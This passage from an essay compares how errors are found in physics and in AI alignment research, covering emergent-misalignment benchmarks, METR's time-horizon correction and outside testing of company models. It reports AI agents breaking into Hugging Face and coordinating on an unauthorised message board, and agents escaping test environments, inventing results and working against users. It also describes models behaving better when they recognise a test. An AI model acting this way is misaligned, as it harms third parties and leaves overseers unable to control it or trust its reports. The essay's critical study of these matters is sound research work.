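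Since then researchers have begun to argue about how to measure misalignment. Most studies copied the original scoring, in which a language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 and coherent answers below 30 count as misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the resulting misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off, and that a model that has only become less competent can look misaligned.

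They wrote a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls showed almost no effect.

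Models with nearly the same overall rate differed widely in which behaviours had changed, so two studies that report the same rate may have found different changes. A weakness of this benchmark is that Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated runs on the same model sometimes gave different results.

The large replication came about 15 months after the first paper, and the critics did not need the original team's cooperation. The remaining finding is real but narrower than the first reports suggested.

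### Models that outsiders cannot rerun

Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o but couldn't save copies of it during training, so they couldn't test early stopping on the model that had started the debate. Instead, they lowered its learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to 3 per cent of the original. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding skill.

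Findings on a company's own training are harder to check. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning (training by reward) like that used for the company's products. Only Anthropic can rerun that experiment. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on examples of cheating, and Schreiber and Goldstein describe the resulting misalignment as weak or absent. Outsiders can't tell whether the open models were too small, whether a model has to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning rather than from examples, or whether something in Anthropic's setup mattered.

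Rival companies can fill part of the gap. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from running their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 compared well. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced the number of wrong answers.

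This was an independent check on the models' behaviour, because each company used tests that the other had not designed, and each had a commercial motive to find faults. However, it covered only released models, and neither company could examine how the other had trained them.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour.

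Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. People had previously attributed the attack to one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

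As in the joint analysis by the BICEP2 and Planck teams, outsiders here worked with the data of the group under scrutiny. But each of those teams had maps that the other needed, so they could bargain as equals. METR and Redwood had nothing comparable to offer, and OpenAI could redact their report. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this because they can't see what was removed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted on the day of publication that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

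According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since also called for companies to track such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The researchers would need permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escaping from a test environment, inventing results and working against their users.

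In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. If those evaluators could rerun experiments on unreleased models and publish what they found, they would give alignment research something like the independent check that OPERA got from a second detector in the next hall. How close they come to that will depend on who appoints them and who can edit their reports.

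ICARUS and OPERA knew they were timing the same pulses, but outsiders who get access to an AI model may still test the wrong version. The statistician Alexander Barry, who does some work with METR, has pointed out that several outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, including METR's, used an early version that seems notably less capable than the one launched in April 2026.

### METR's time horizon and its correction

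METR is best known for the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon measures capability rather than alignment, but people worried about alignment follow it closely as a sign of how fast the systems they want to control are improving. It is also one of the few numbers in the field with a published uncertainty and a public history of corrections.

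METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and several attempts at each. It then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. METR fits h and β to the observed successes and failures.

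Until 3 March 2026 its calculation also included a penalty proportional to β². Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a fit from taking extreme values. This one made all the curves slightly too shallow.

A small error in the slope, β, matters because most tasks are much shorter than the best models' time horizons. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person 1.2 hours. The curve falls to 50 per cent at about 12 hours if β is 0.60, but at about 10 hours if β is 0.65. The same results on 1.2-hour tasks therefore give an estimated horizon that is a sixth shorter.

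Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. METR recorded the change in a dated list of updates in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 33 days after publishing new estimates in January and about a year after introducing the measure. On 20 March METR (2026) published a long explanation, which its website credits to Barry. He described the mistake in detail but did not say who had found it or how.

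The correction did not change the broad picture. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors had estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, a 20 per cent cut amounts to about five weeks of progress. The same author complained that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

After seeing one clear mistake, Barry looked for others. His main example was Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon of any model.

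| Possible source of error | Effect on the 50 per cent horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35 per cent lower |
| Including tasks that are publicly available | 40 per cent lower for Opus 4.6 without them, little change for most others |
| Errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps 30 per cent lower, but anything from 0 to 60 |

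Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog whose author works at METR, gives the published range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, with an estimate of about 12. The range reflects statistical error, mainly from having few long tasks, and METR can narrow it by adding more. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of the range for one model from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

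A badly chosen curve or a wrong task length is a systematic error, and the published range doesn't account for such errors. Most of Barry's alternatives lower the estimate, so their effects would not cancel out. He found that the resulting estimates generally stayed within the range, but only because the range is so wide.

Barry was least certain about the task lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In a forum reply to someone else's reanalysis of the data, he wrote that he was surprised critics did not raise this more often. OPERA's critics also missed the faulty fibre connection, but they had no way to inspect it. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so its critics could have examined the estimated times, and probably the penalty too.

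Barry also had to rely on a company's word for one of his checks. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7, possibly because the model had seen those tasks in training. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. Barry's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the most important tasks, and the model did well on similar tasks elsewhere. He concluded that a handful of tasks could simply have a large effect.

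METR has been equally open about problems with a different method. In a randomised trial, it found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed them up, and that the trial method no longer gives reliable results. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work faster. The results therefore understated the benefit.

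### Planted signals and calibration

Some alignment researchers now plant known signals, as the IBM group did with its pushes. Domingues and colleagues trained a model on data that directly targeted one of their eight behaviours, and reported the expected rise in that behaviour separately, as a check that the benchmark could detect it. METR tested automated monitors by giving AI agents a second task alongside their normal one and checking whether another model detected it.

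The comparison with physics fails in one important way, because AI systems, unlike neutrinos, can behave differently when they are being tested. METR's progress report describes AI systems as typically aware that they are in a test, and as behaving better when they are aware of it. So although a planted misbehaviour can show that a test catches a model that misbehaves during tests, it can't show that the test would catch a model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

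METR is considering more realistic simulations, and probes that might detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. Such a probe would have to avoid the problem contrast-consistent search had, of responding to some other feature that fits equally well.

Null results are also weak because a test can leave out the prompts that trigger the misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three ways to prevent emergent misalignment. All three reduced it, but the treated models still misbehaved when the prompt contained certain triggers, some of which were harmless. A developer who ran only the standard questions could have concluded that the problem was gone.

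Calibration is also uneven. Most of these studies use a language model as the judge, so the judge is part of the measuring instrument. Schreiber and Goldstein had a second model rescore 100 completions, and the two models agreed only moderately. When the original judge rescored the same completions, it gave the same score 94 per cent of the time. The judge is consistent, but it could be making the same error each time.

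Companies can also withdraw or replace the models that serve as judges, and then nobody can repeat the calibration. Domingues and colleagues partly avoid this by averaging the results of two judges, one of which is an open model that researchers can keep.

### Whether theory can flag an improbable result

Relativity holds that nothing travels faster than light, so physicists had a reason to doubt OPERA's result before anyone had examined a cable. Alignment researchers have expectations but no comparable limit. Before 2025, most would have expected fine-tuning a model on a narrow task to change little besides how it does that task. That expectation was not quantitative, and the discovery of emergent misalignment showed that it was wrong for at least some models. If researchers had trusted it as much as physicists trust the speed-of-light limit, they would have dismissed a real effect.

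Competing theories of the effect have since appeared. According to one, fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character, or persona, that the model has already learned to imitate. Others emphasise the intentions that the training examples imply, or features of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that these theories make different predictions but can't yet be tested against one another, because each rests on a different combination of models, data and code. Cohen and Glashow calculated what else should have happened if OPERA was right, and ICARUS looked for it. No theory of fine-tuning yet allows such a calculation.

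Theory can also make some claims easier to accept. Since at least 2008, theorists have argued that capable AI systems would tend to gain resources and resist being switched off, whatever their goals. A report that a model has deceived its developers therefore agrees with what many alignment researchers already expect. BICEP2's claim benefited from similar agreement with theory.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theoretical framework. It warns that research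 on scheming could repeat these mistakes and recommends ways to avoid them.

One of the ape-language researchers also corrected himself. In the 1970s Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences in sign language. After the project ended, he went through the video recordings and found that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' signs. In 1979 he published his conclusion that Nim had not learned to make sentences. He could check this because the recordings showed what the teachers did as well as what Nim did. Alignment researchers can make a similar check possible by publishing their full prompts and transcripts, so that others can see how far the experimenters steered the model towards the behaviour they reported.

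Researchers who study scheming have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. An anecdote is poor evidence of how often a behaviour happens, but a single well-documented case can show that it is possible, and for a dangerous one that may be what developers most need to know. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the paper appeared, is also hard to call an anecdote. Hundreds of agents took part and left more than 70,000 messages and files, and nobody had staged the attack as a test.

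The concern about interpretation still applies. According to the Washington Examiner, the agents were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation. They may have been pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them by means it had not allowed, which is dangerous but different from having a hidden goal of their own. The evidence for what the agents did is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why they did it. BICEP2's team failed to separate its measurement from its explanation, and research on scheming makes the same mistake whenever it reports a model's intentions as though they had been measured.

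A better theory would have to state in advance what behaviour would be evidence against scheming. Otherwise, people can read a model's cooperation as either good alignment or successful concealment, and no result can settle which it is. Goodman made the same complaint about the sterile neutrino.

### Who checks, and where they publish

Machine learning conferences publish many papers and have few ways to correct them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that peer review has let through misleading, incorrect and perhaps even fraudulent studies, and that conferences sometimes highlight such work. They propose that each conference set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish challenges to earlier papers and get credit for them. They include a sample submission about a paper that ICLR, a leading conference, selected for a talk in 2025.

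A dedicated track would help most with errors in moderately important papers. Critics of a famous result can already get attention, as the critics of sparse autoencoders did. A graduate student who finds that an ordinary paper is wrong has to persuade reviewers that the refutation is interesting, even when few people cared about the original. The sample submission doesn't test this, because it also concerns a paper that a conference had singled out.

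Alignment researchers can publish criticism faster on public forums, where the first doubts about contrast-consistent search appeared. In early 2026 an outsider posted a reanalysis of METR's data, and people involved in the original work replied underneath. Barry reported that his own version gave time horizons at 80 per cent success about twice as long as METR's. He attributed some of the gap to how his model selected its data. The penalty that METR removed in March had also been shortening those horizons and may have contributed to the gap.

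These exchanges are quick and often technical, but nobody has to answer an objection. A forum post also doesn't change the published paper, so someone who reads only the paper may never learn of the objection.

The two large studies of emergent misalignment came from universities, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and ETH Zürich. Schreiber and Goldstein scored more than a million answers and fine-tuned a model with 671 billion parameters, so academics can still do this work on open models. But they need companies to keep releasing large ones, because the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

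A company that tests its own model has less reason to look for errors in reassuring results, because a finding that the model is safe helps the company sell it. Outside testers can choose what to examine but have limited time. METR warns readers not to treat its list of measurements as complete, and says it prioritizes models whose evaluation is relevant to the risks of autonomous AI.

Some people close to the work correct themselves in public. In January 2026 *Planned Obsolescence* forecast that the best models would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within about two months it called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and METR corrected its time horizons and continued to publish them. None of these people had built a career on the claim they revised, as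 Weber had on his. A company that has announced that its model is safe is in a harder position, because withdrawing the claim may mean withdrawing the product.

Almost all the examples of checking concern surprising or influential results. Nobody competes to refute a routine report that a new model passed its safety tests. An error in such a report could be more dangerous than one in a startling claim, because developers rely on these reports when deciding whether to release models.

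The table applies the seven conditions from the physics cases and adds the question about theory. "Partial" means the condition holds for some important results but not others.

| Condition | Physics example | Evidence from alignment research | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate group can examine the same object without the suspect part | ICARUS timed the same neutrino pulses with its own fibre and electronics | Anyone can test open models, but outsiders see unreleased ones only by invitation | Partial |
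| Outsiders can finish a test within months | CERN arranged short pulses within weeks, and Planck had already mapped the dust | Critics tested contrast-consistent search and Gemma Scope within about five months | Present for open models |
| The claim has a stated size and uncertainty | OPERA reported 60.7 nanoseconds with its errors | METR gives a range and has estimated several errors outside it; rates of emergent misalignment depend on the judge, and claims about scheming rarely have a size | Partial |
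| People who find nothing have first detected a planted signal | IBM's program found 98 of 100 pushes | Some studies plant known behaviours, but models may recognise a test | Partial |
| Calibrations have dates, and someone has repeated them | OPERA had last measured its fibre delay in 2007 | METR dates its corrections, but had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks | Partial |
| Claimants can afford to be wrong | OPERA returned to tau neutrinos, though its two leaders resigned | METR and DeepMind's team revised their views and carried on; companies sell the models they test | Partial |
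| Someone regularly rechecks ordinary results | Hardly anyone checked MINOS's 2007 neutrino speed | Critics choose famous results, and the refutations track is a proposal to widen this | Absent |
| Theory identifies improbable claims in advance | Relativity and the 1987 supernova counted against OPERA | Theories of fine-tuning compete, and theory makes scheming seem likely rather than unlikely | Absent |
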